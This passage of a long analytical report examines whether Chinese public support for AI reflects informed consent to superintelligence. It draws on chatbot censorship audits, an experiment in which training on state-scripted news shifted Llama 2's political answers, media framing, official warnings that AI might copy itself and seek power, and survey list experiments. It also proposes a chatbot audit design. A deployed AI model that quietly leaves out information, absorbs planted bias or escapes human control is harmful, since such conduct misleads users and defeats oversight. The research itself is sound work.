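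Companies may have decided that refusing too many questions was safer than refusing too few. The standard's limit on unnecessary refusals may not prevent this, because each company writes its own test questions and may include criticism of a policy among those to refuse.

American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. These refusals may have been meant to protect the user, since organising a protest in China can be dangerous. A refusal to help with Chinese politics therefore doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused it. Liu and colleagues also compared the two groups of models on political and non-political harmful requests. The gap between the groups was 18 percentage points larger on political requests, but with so few models this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

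The Chinese-language version of the experiment is the most relevant to Chinese users. The effect of organising was almost the same as in English, at 29 percentage points compared with 27. The gap between China and foreign countries remained but was about 42 points smaller, partly because the models deflected more often. In 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English, they recommended official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use.

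Users who receive a refusal or see a deletion notice know that something is missing, but they have much less reason to suspect this when a chatbot gives a polite, on-topic reply.

### Answers that leave things out

DeepSeek's R1 model displays a written chain of reasoning before its answer, so researchers could look for missing information more directly. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from censored articles archived by China Digital Times, then compared its reasoning with its answers.

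DeepSeek blocked only 12 topics outright, four with an error message and eight with a blank reply. On another 72, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. These 72 topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

Many of the other answers seemed softened. To estimate what R1 would have written without filtering, the researchers gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model and asked it to answer. R1's own answers used words such as "government", "transparency" and "oversight" less often than these reconstructed ones. On broad social issues, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and both words are common in *People's Daily*.

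Counting words is a crude way to detect censorship, because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its name or repeat the name without giving useful information. The second model also came from DeepSeek and may have had similar restrictions, so the comparison could have missed anything both models left out. The 72 off-topic answers are therefore stronger evidence than the word counts.

Newer models may rely more on this kind of softening. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. It measured refusals separately from answers that advanced the government's account of a subject, such as calling detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers advancing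 the government's account became more common. The generations also differed in size and design, so tighter political control is only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, counting only refusals would have made Qwen appear to be becoming more open.

### Propaganda in the training data

China's media system also affects chatbots that the country's rules do not cover. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched a large public collection of text used to train models for long passages that matched either news articles scripted by the Party's Publicity Department or articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

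About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other websites first, and a company could not remove it just by excluding *People's Daily*.

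To test whether scripted articles change a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on them. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama 2 answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

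Waight and colleagues then looked for signs of the same influence in commercial American models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which was which. The raters judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. The companies don't publish their training data, so this is indirect evidence that propaganda was the cause. Ordinary patriotic writing in Chinese could account for some of the difference, although the Llama experiment suggests that scripted news has an effect of its own.

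Someone in China who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT would therefore avoid the Measures but not all of the state's influence, at least when asking in Chinese. People who know English could reduce that influence by asking in English.

### A test for questions about AI risk

These audits measure how language models handle Chinese politics, not how Chinese chatbots answer questions about AI risk. Qiu and colleagues found no censorship on their 22 technology and science topics, and they used "Artificial Intelligence" as one of 20 harmless topics for comparison. But for those 20 topics they asked R1 to comment on a social issue and did not mention China, so an ordinary answer does not show what the model would say about a Chinese laboratory.

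Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method to find out. Three requests would cover most of what matters for consent.

| Request | Versions to compare | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how people could lose control of a superintelligence | No country named; the same question to Chinese and foreign chatbots | Whether Chinese chatbots hold back the technical argument |
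| Explain how a leading laboratory could lose control of one | Chinese, American and invented laboratories | Whether they hold back when the danger comes from China |
| Draft a petition asking the government to halt development | Chinese, American and invented governments; a petition to speed development up | Whether they block organising, and whether the opinion matters |

Chatbots may have more information about safety failures at American laboratories because journalists have written more about them, so a thin answer to the second request about a Chinese laboratory could reflect a lack of information. The researchers could avoid this problem by including the same short, invented account of an incident in every version and changing only the names. The chatbot would then need no outside information, and any difference between the answers would have to come from the setting.

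The petition request also needs a comparison, because a chatbot could refuse it either for being a petition or for the opinion it expresses. Asking for a private essay in favour of halting AI development would help show which, as would asking for a petition about something harmless, such as library opening hours.

The researchers should ask in Chinese, many times and in several wordings. Chinese models often deflect, so counting refusals would not be enough. Raters who did not know which version they were reading could check whether each answer covered a list of points, such as why a laboratory in a race might ignore warnings or who would control the system if it worked. The researchers should also test the public apps. The audits mostly used the versions for developers, and Pan and Xu found in manual checks that companies may also delete whole conversations or suspend accounts.

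The researchers could also ask what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. The answers would be easy to score, since a good one would mention both of the statement's conditions, which *People's Daily* left out.

If the chatbots handled political questions about AI as they handle questions about other policies, they would explain the technical danger fairly well, be vaguer about a Chinese laboratory and often refuse to draft the petition, even one in favour of faster development. Chinese articles about "AI 2027" follow a similar pattern, so asking a chatbot would not help a reader find what those articles left out. But the chatbots might do better, because they can draw on far more text than a journalist with a deadline, and companies may not have thought of AI laboratories as a sensitive subject. If the chatbots answered all three requests equally well in every setting, they would be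 one of the easiest ways for Chinese readers to learn about the risks of their own country's AI programme.

### Services that the public cannot use

The exemption in Article 2 is a reason to think the rules have a limited effect on what people in China know about AI. A university or company can run a model without political restrictions if it keeps the model in-house. The engineers and scientists who most need frank answers about loss of control can therefore get them lawfully, and they are also best placed to alert everyone else.

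This argument works better for the Statement's first condition, scientific consensus, than for its second, public buy-in. Many of the specialists on whom consensus depends work in exempt organisations, while the rules apply to the services that the rest of the public uses. A small company cannot avoid the rules by building an app on another company's model, because Article 22 also covers services provided through programming interfaces. A scientist who learned something alarming from an unrestricted model would still have to publish it on a platform that the CAC regulates.

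The exemption may not fully free specialists from the restrictions. Developers can build restrictions into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the restrictions. Yang, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such restrictions in the weights of DeepSeek's R1. Staff at an exempt laboratory could retrain such a model or use a foreign one, but they would first have to notice the restrictions.

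The effect is also limited because the articles that answer a question stay online when a chatbot avoids it. Chinese readers can still find long accounts of loss of control over AI on Sina Finance and WeChat. Evasive chatbots would do more damage if people asked them for summaries instead of reading the articles. Evasion is also harder for outsiders to detect than deletion, because archivists can save an article before censors remove it, but usually only the person who asked the question sees the chatbot's answer.

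## How official media present AI

A chatbot's evasions affect only people who ask it questions. Most people learn about AI from the news they happen to see, and a newspaper can mislead them without printing anything false or deleting anything.

Official media can shape opinion by framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that a certain reading of it seems natural. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. People chose surgery more often when they read that 90 of every 100 patients survived the operation than when they read that 10 of every 100 died. Both descriptions were true and gave the same information. A newspaper can also choose which facts to mention.

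The communication scholar Robert Entman argued in 1993 that a frame can settle what the problem is, what caused it and what should be done about it. When it does, readers may never think to ask these questions.

China's government has sought to create public enthusiasm for AI. In its 2017 AI plan, it told officials to use old and new media to publicise progress quickly, build a consensus across society in favour of AI's healthy development, and guide public opinion. A campaign like this could win people's support for AI without informing them about it.

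### AI as national strength

Techno-nationalism presents technological progress as both a measure of national strength and a national duty. The 2017 plan described AI as "the strategic technology leading the future" and said that the major developed countries were already using it to become more competitive and secure. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI, and that August the government published its "AI+" plan for spreading the technology through the economy and society. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which Xinhua published in English, Xi called intelligent manufacturing "another shining hallmark of Chinese modernization" (Xi, 2026).

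On 17 August 2026, *People's Daily* ran two articles about AI in an unusual layout on its front page. China Media Project (2026) describes matching columns below the masthead, in imitation of a traditional Chinese couplet. The left-hand article promised that AI in China would develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way. The right-hand one described how China would share AI with poorer countries. Both credited Chinese wisdom and the state's ability to coordinate the whole nation's efforts. David Bandurski, the project's director, reads this as a claim that China's political system is superior.

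Such articles can be accurate. China has a large AI industry, and Xi could point to real products, such as a weather-warning system that China will share with 30 countries. But these products are limited tools with obvious uses, and pride in them is no reason to want a system that outperforms all humans. Because the word "AI" covers both, pride in the tools can easily carry over to such a system. Presenting AI as a measure of national strength also makes doubts harder to voice, because anyone who wants to develop it more slowly then seems to want a weaker China.

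### A shared good that Americans obstruct

On 25 June 2026 the website of *People's Daily* published a long article in English about American hostility to Chinese AI. People's Daily Online (2026) reported that experts considered AI "a shared asset of humanity", and accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of "fabricating false narratives" about China.

The article did give examples. Xi and Donald Trump had agreed in May to begin government talks on AI. That month the American journalist Taylor Lorenz had also exposed an influencer campaign by a group called Build American AI, which promoted American AI and portrayed China's as a threat. The article also mentioned real dangers, including "potential autonomous risks", and one expert called the two countries' concerns about each other understandable.

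The selection was still one-sided. The experts explained what Americans stood to gain, such as protecting their market share and their country's dominance. On China, they discussed its proposals at the United Nations and a translation system that had helped earthquake relief in Myanmar. None of them discussed what Chinese companies or officials might gain, which readers would also need to know to give informed consent.

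The article was in English, so its main audience was foreign. The same is true of Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), which an American press-release service distributed the day after Xi's speech. But Chinese readers got the generous part of the story from the August front page and the hostile part from the state broadcaster, which claimed that calls to slow AI down were an American plot.

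### Job fears and retraining

*People's Daily* published an article on 20 July 2026 about strengthening AI's "job-creating effect". Five weeks later it answered a reader's question about what jobs AI would offer and how ordinary people could seize the new opportunities. The question implies that there will be opportunities and that individuals are responsible for seizing them.

Farquharson (2026) found in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that state media stressed retraining over protecting existing jobs. A series in *People's Daily* presented data labelling, AI video generation and the training of industrial robots as exciting new work. Some social media users described the data-labelling and AI-training jobs as repetitive and badly paid, and said employers did not value the training certificates. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that a March 2026 *People's Daily* commentary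 described a list of education plans as a safety net for workers, although none of the plans would redistribute money.

Zhu Yonghua's commentary of 26 October 2026, on an official news site in Hunan province, shows the frame at its most reasonable. Zhu cites research on several hundred million job advertisements, which found that AI mostly rearranges the tasks within a job and seldom abolishes the job. Zhu also reports a serious problem: AI is taking over entry-level office work that pays 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, including the tasks on which beginners used to learn. Zhu recommends that universities change their courses faster and that workers move towards tasks that need on-the-spot judgement and someone to take responsibility. Zhu concludes that an employment-friendly approach means nobody should be left behind unnoticed as AI accelerates, but does not mean making AI slow down to wait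 for everyone.

In Zhu's image, the train's speed is a given and the only question is how the passengers can hold on. Holding on may be sensible advice for today's AI, although many of the economists in Farquharson's survey expect jobs to disappear faster than new ones appear, even without anything like superintelligence. But it is poor advice for superintelligence, which would by definition outperform people at the new jobs as well as the old ones.

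### Anxiety as the problem

In early 2026 many people in China rushed to try OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, responded with an article whose headline Sheehan translates as "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The newspaper asked companies not to exaggerate what their products could do or ignore security risks, and asked platforms to stop telling people they would be left behind.

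These requests were fair because Chinese media and video platforms had been urging people to learn the latest tool or miss out on a good job. But the headline treats a machine that might escape control and a public that worries about AI as similar problems that both need to be controlled.

The overseas edition of *People's Daily* also took up the subject, in an article of 19 October 2026 on how "you and I" should face technology anxiety. The article opened with the fear of missing out. Both newspapers present the anxious person as someone who wants to keep up with AI. Someone who fears loss of control may want AI to stop, and advice on coping with change does not address that fear.

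Official outlets also publish writers who dispute this frame. Zhuang Jiachi, a sociologist in Beijing, argued in a commentary for the state broadcaster's website in August 2026 that people are not anxious about AI merely because they don't understand it. Zhuang used a survey by Tencent and Fudan University, in which 6,691 people answered two rounds of questions. Skilled AI users scored 71.3 on an anxiety index, compared with 60.5 for beginners. They were also more confident about adapting, probably because they could see more clearly both what AI could do and how quickly their own skills might lose value. Zhuang warned that "learn AI" could become a new personal duty, so that people who lost their jobs would get the blame for not having studied.

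### From Luddites to a problem of governance

Official media used to be much less patient with these worries. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* quotes a Xinhua commentary from when drivers were complaining about self-driving taxis. Xinhua said people who saw the taxis as a "monstrous threat" were like a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine, as the Luddites did in nineteenth-century England.

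Sheehan traces the change partly to Wuhan, where in June 2024 a taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint became a top trending topic in July, after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, and several AI policy advisers told Sheehan that it had altered official thinking. Sheehan also asked roughly a dozen such advisers to rank seven AI risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. The group was tiny and Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but government documents changed in the same direction.

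By late 2026 official writers were treating job loss as something the authorities had to manage. On 27 October People's Daily Online ran a commentary whose headline expressed hope that human-machine cooperation would outpace the replacement of people by machines. A week later, Tu Jianmin wrote in a *Hangzhou Daily* commentary that nobody should dismiss all fears of replacement as excessive anxiety. After rumours that a well-known chilli sauce company was using AI to cut staff, Tu thought the public was right to ask whether the workers had found other jobs and kept their social insurance. Tu still maintained that technology had only ever replaced particular tasks, never employment itself.

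The official account of AI can move towards the critics' view, as it did on who should bear the costs of AI. But even the government's employment guidelines of October 2026, which urged caution about how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI, were about how to introduce the technology rather than whether to.

### Official warnings about loss of control

The state has also published warnings about AI itself. In September 2025 a standards committee under the CAC released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in *China Daily*, quoted the framework's most alarming passage. The drafters could not rule out that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, gather resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". A Shanghai researcher wrote on the CAC's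 website that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity. A week later the CAC began its campaign against excessive pessimism online.

Version 2.0 of the framework also predicts "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". Version 1.0, published a year earlier, said only that AI was changing traditional views of employment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version added a category for AI's wider effects on society and a scale of five risk levels, the highest of which is "extremely serious".

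Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the framework isn't binding. They think its main audience is Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers. That makes it better evidence of sincere concern than a document written to impress foreigners, but it also means that few ordinary readers will have seen it. To guard against loss of control, the drafters recommend that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures all apply to a system that somebody has already built, and they might not work on a superintelligence that could anticipate being switched off.

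Xi's speech in July 2026 gave the subject more prominence. He asked how people would get along with "thinking machines", called for early-warning and emergency systems, and wanted AI to remain "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that the Chinese speech contained the word *shikong*, "loss of control", which Xi was not known to have used about AI before. Xiaomeng Lu adds that safety had usually come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI. Arcesati is not sure, however, that the leadership meant the risks that worry foreign safety researchers. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had given human control a broader meaning that included preserving people's own judgement.

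Xi also said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and compared it to a fine horse that gallops "with both speed and stability". Six months earlier, Zeng Yi had told *People's Daily* readers that a superintelligence would not be a tool. If Zeng is right, nobody can promise both speed and stability. The public would need to hear about this disagreement before it could give informed consent.

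### What *anquan* covers

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from enemies), but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. In the official English text of the speech, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. The bilingual version in the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), has "safety" in the same place, and both translations are correct.

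In official use, *anquan* also includes political security, which in practice means protecting the Communist Party's rule. Colville notes in *How China Sees AI Safety* that the national standard for testing chatbots lists violations of the core socialist values first among "safety" risks. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, tests whether a chatbot accepts that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that academic research can be a form of terrorism and extremism.

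Colville was replying to Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging. The two views are compatible. Framework 2.0 takes loss of control seriously, and Sheehan and Singer describe the underlying fear as AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". An official can sincerely want to prevent both a rogue superintelligence and a chatbot that criticises the government, and call both goals *anquan*.

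"Controllable" is just as broad. Arcesati explains that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", so a government that promises *anquan* and controllable AI appears to be promising the same thing. But people consent to an act under a description, as the parents at Alder Hey did. Someone who agreed to a "safe and controllable" superintelligence, meaning one that would not kill anybody, might not realise that the same words also covered one that kept the Party in power permanently.

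### Evidence from content analyses and experiments

Quoted articles can show that a frame exists, but to find out how common it is, researchers need to analyse a large number of articles in the same way. *The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media* (Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju, 2026) examines 343 articles from 2024 in two regional newspapers. The researchers used software to find the words most characteristic of each newspaper and the words that tended to appear together, then read 49 of the articles closely. *Dazhong Daily*, in Shandong province, mainly presented AI as a way to modernise industry and carry out government policy. *Yangcheng Evening News*, in the southern province of Guangdong, wrote more about international technology and markets.

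Chinese newspapers can therefore present AI differently even when they follow the same national policy, but both accounts are about what AI is good for. The study was designed to compare the two newspapers, so it does not show how much space either gave to danger. An older comparison of *People's Daily Online* and WeChat by Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer found that the discussion on WeChat was largely positive too. Companies with products to sell write many of the articles there, which could explain the positive tone without censorship.

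Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest that official framing can change people's opinions. In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing* (2022), Jennifer Pan, Zijie Shao and Yiqing Xu showed people television news segments about issues on which the Chinese government had reversed its position, framed to match the new one. Viewers moved towards the new position whatever they had believed before, and the effect was still there up to 48 hours later.

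*How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) tested the effects of nationalist videos on more than 6,800 people in China. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, in some cases for up to a week, but did not improve their opinion of the government's performance. If this also holds for AI, nationalist coverage may increase people's distrust of foreigners who want to stop superintelligence more than it increases their trust in their own government to handle it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same argument for stopping superintelligence and attributing it at random to an American company, a Chinese scientist or nobody.

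Both effects were short-lived, but people see an experimental video once and read official media every day. Repetition might strengthen the effects, or people might get bored and stop paying attention.

### The race in American coverage

American politicians and technology executives also often present AI in nationalist terms, arguing that the United States must build the most powerful systems before China does. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race was under way, partly because it discourages careful public discussion.

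Chinese official language about AI sounds less competitive than American language. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. But the two have a similar effect because both draw attention to what other countries are doing. Americans hear that China is racing, and readers of *People's Daily* hear that "some developed countries" are developing AI at full speed. A person in either country who hears only this will probably see stopping as a kind of surrender.

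The two countries differ in whether people may openly dispute how AI is presented. Lorenz could expose Build American AI's influencer campaign, and *People's Daily Online* used that reporting to criticise American propaganda. A Chinese journalist who investigated how the Central Propaganda Department promotes AI would have trouble publishing the results.

### The option of not building superintelligence

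The official texts quoted above are mostly about how AI can strengthen the country, how workers should adapt and how people can keep the technology under control. They don't deny that China could choose not to build superintelligence, but someone could read all of them carefully without noticing that this choice was still open.

These frames make it harder for people to refuse superintelligence, even when the facts in the articles are correct. Similarly, a doctor might accurately explain a drug's dose and side effects but never mention that the patient could do without it. The patient might then take the drug without realising that refusing was possible.

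Zeng's interview and the state broadcaster's article did publicly discuss the option of slowing down. But Zeng was advising governments, and the broadcaster was warning against foreigners. Neither suggested that Chinese readers should have a say in the decision.

Neither content analysis measured how often official media mention the possibility of not building superintelligence, so it is uncertain how typical these articles are. Researchers could take a random sample of *People's Daily* articles on AI and record how many mention this possibility, who proposes it and whether the writer takes it seriously. They would have to do the same with American newspapers for comparison, since most American articles about AI probably don't mention it either.

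## What survey support for AI in China shows

In surveys, people in China express more favorable views of AI than people almost anywhere else. These results don't establish the strong public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence demands, because the pollsters asked about something much more modest than superintelligence and didn't reach a representative sample of the country.

### What the pollsters asked

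The best-known figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, filled in an online questionnaire. One question was how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". In China 69% said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Only Nigeria had a higher figure, at 74%. According to the university and KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, 10% thought the risks were greater, which leaves about a fifth who thought the two were balanced.

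The polling company Ipsos found even more enthusiasm when it surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between 20 March and 3 April 2026. According to Malay Mail (2026), 85% of those in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. In China, 83% said AI products excited them, compared with 33% in the United States. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Gillespie and colleagues let them answer that benefits and risks were balanced, so the gap between their 69% and Ipsos's 85% doesn't show that Chinese support rose.

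Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Ipsos asked about products and services. Neither survey asked about superintelligence, so their results don't show that people who approve of current AI tools would also approve of it.

No published poll appears to have asked a cross-section of people in China whether anyone should build superintelligence. The closest is a poll about the 2023 pause letter, run by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing institute headed by Zeng Yi. *Survey*, an article on Chinese students' views of AI risk, reports that 27.4% of the centre's respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In American polls with similar questions, between 51% and 61% of respondents supported a pause.

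Chinese support for a pause was lower, but 27.4% is still high for a country where only 10% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The samples and questions differed, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. But the figures suggest that some people like AI and still want a pause on the most powerful systems.

Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports on 1,028 responses that two researchers collected in 2024 from students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two leading universities. 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, but about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. They ranked AI last in a list of possible threats to humanity's existence, and a smaller share supported a pause than in the American polls. These students may know more about AI than most Chinese people, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

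### Worry among the same people

Other surveys have found a lot of worry about AI. ChinaTalk reports that the Tencent Research Institute, part of the company that owns WeChat, surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025. Nearly 80% were worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger people were more anxious about their careers. In a survey of young people that *People's Daily* reported the same year, 71.59% were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only housing and living costs worried them more. But that answer combined employment and AI, so people who were worried about finding a good job for any reason could have chosen it.

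This kind of worry dates back to at least 2018. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) describes a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster and Tencent, in which 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, although they also thought AI had great potential.

Gillespie and colleagues found the same mixture. Although China had the lowest share of the 47 countries, 67% of respondents there were at least moderately concerned about AI's possible harms. China was also one of only five countries where job loss was the main or joint main concern. A respondent can consistently expect AI to be useful and to take her job. The question about benefits and risks asks her for an overall judgment, and her answer doesn't show which benefits and risks she considered.

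### Who answers online surveys

Online samples in China lean heavily towards educated people in cities. In the Chinese sample of Gillespie and colleagues, 76% had a university degree, while about 15% of the population had any higher education in the 2020 census. The sample was also more urban than the country, and people over 65 made up 10% of it, compared with 17% nationally.

The pattern of differences between countries did not change when Gillespie and colleagues accounted for age and education. This is good evidence that educated Chinese people are more positive about AI than educated Americans. It is much weaker evidence about the views of farmers who have never joined a survey panel.

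Results from India show how unrepresentative such a panel can be. In the same study, 92% of Indian respondents said they used AI at least every few months, while Pew Research Center found that only 14% of people in India had heard a lot about AI. The questions differed, but it is hard to see how both results could describe the same public.

The skew probably makes support for AI in China look higher than it is, because across all the countries, people who were younger, richer or university-educated trusted AI more. Support among all Chinese adults may therefore be lower than 69%, though nobody knows by how much.

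### Three explanations of high support

High support could come from people who are sincere and informed, people who are sincere but uninformed, or people who hide their doubts from the pollster. China surely has people of all three kinds, and the survey figures do not show how many there are of each.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public, or to a pollster, that differs from one's private view. He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. People who disliked the government but saw no one else complain kept quiet, which led others to keep quiet too. Once a few spoke up, many more learned that others shared their view.

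Researchers can estimate how common such concealment is with a list experiment. Suppose they survey 2,000 people and randomly divide them into two equal groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". They report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Their average is 1.90. The other group reads the same three statements and a sensitive one, "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership", and their average is 2.57. The groups are otherwise alike, so the difference must come from the extra statement:

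2.57 − 1.90 = 0.67

About 67% of people therefore support Xi's leadership. If 94% say so when asked directly, then about 27% of people claim a support they do not feel. (The averages are invented, but the percentages are close to real ones.)

The method protects respondents because someone who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements they agree with. This protection fails for anyone who agrees with all the statements or none, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will accept or reject all of them. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the estimate could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low.

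### How much opposition people conceal

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran such experiments online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. They matched their samples to the Chinese census by age, gender, income and province. The table compares their June results for direct questions with their list estimates. It also includes results from *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), which surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018.

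| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi's leadership (2020) | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people (2020) | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best (2020) | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Supports ending the presidential term limit (2018) | 59.6% | About 37% |
| Trusts the central government (2018) | 90.4% | 76.7% |
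| Trusts the local government (2018) | 72.3% | 67% |

Carter, Carter and Schick put the average overstatement of support at 28.5 percentage points in one part of their article and 25.5 in another. Both are about twice the 14-point average that an analysis of 21 studies found in authoritarian countries. In June, 64% of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8% of those said they were afraid of the consequences. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents indicated that fear would keep them from protesting. The researchers think even the list estimates of support may be too high, because some people probably suspected that the authorities could see their answers.

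Other studies found less concealment. Nicholson and Huang describe a face-to-face survey of a nationally representative sample from 2012–13, in which the gap was only 4 points. Two online studies found gaps of 25 and 28 points. These results differ too much to support a single rate, but the amount of concealment clearly depends on the subject. In Nicholson and Huang's own survey, it was about 5 points for distrust in local officials and more than 22 points for opposition to letting Xi stay in office indefinitely.

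### Is AI a sensitive subject?

A question about whether AI products do more good than harm is probably closer to the question about local officials than to the one about Xi. It doesn't mention the Party, and *People's Daily* has printed both the young people's worries and Zeng Yi's case for slowing down. Survey respondents also often expressed worry. Nearly 80% said that AI might make their skills worthless, which would be odd if they thought that only enthusiasm was safe.

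The students at Peking and Tsinghua also seem to have answered freely, although they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. In a comment on *Survey*, one of the researchers recalled that no student they spoke to seemed worried about taking part. The students ranked surveillance as their top concern about AI, above misinformation and existential risk. Students trying to please the authorities would probably not have chosen such an awkward answer. But students at the country's best universities may have, or believe they have, less to fear than other people.

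If people in China overstated their approval of AI by 5 points, as with local government, the KPMG figure would fall from 69% to 64%, still far above the American 35%. If they overstated it by 28.5 points, as with the Party itself, the KPMG figure would fall to about 40%, eliminating most of the gap, and the Ipsos figure would fall from 85% to about 56%. Even then, people in China would still appear somewhat more positive than Americans, who presumably have little reason to hide their views.

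If AI is a less sensitive topic, respondents' lack of information is a bigger problem for these surveys than fear of answering honestly. In Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese sample, 64% did have some AI training, and 49% knew of AI laws or policies in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed. But AI training usually teaches people to use AI. A course on writing prompts is unlikely to explain why a superintelligence might escape control, or what the Party could do with one that stayed under control. The 69% who thought China's existing safeguards were sufficient also had little chance to read independent criticism of them.

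Fear would affect survey answers more if pollsters asked about political power. Gillespie and colleagues came close to doing so when they asked whether people were confident that their government would develop and use AI in the public's interest. Confidence in China was among the highest of the countries surveyed, but the question is partly about the Party, so people have more reason to give the expected answer. A question about whether the leadership should control a superintelligence would be even more sensitive.

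### Control or growth

Wang argues that China's quiet about AI reflects "control, not consent", and points out that since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Surveillance makes it harder to start new groups because activists have to find one another, communicate and act together, and AI helps the police to see each step. Wang describes a man who went to a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023 dressed as a surveillance camera. Police questioned him, and the public never learned what happened next.

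Workers have no independent organisations either. ChinaTalk notes that every legal trade union belongs to a single state-run federation, and that people went to jail after workers in Shenzhen tried to organise their own union in 2018.

This convincingly explains why China has no anti-AI movement, but it explains the survey results less well, because people can answer a survey without an organisation. State control could still affect their answers by making them afraid to answer honestly or by keeping information from them. Fear seems limited on this subject. Wang's examples of deleted articles about AI support the second possibility, but there are only a few.

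Some people may also be quiet because they are indifferent. A student who did research in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, told ChinaTalk that residents were neither hostile to the centres nor especially proud of them. They said the centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us".

The main rival explanation is that decades of growth taught people to expect gains from technology. Sheehan notes that China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. People who lived through that period saw their workplaces change repeatedly, and most ended up richer and in better jobs. Sheehan offers this mainly to explain why officials were slow to worry about AI's effect on jobs, but thinks many ordinary people had a similar gut feeling.

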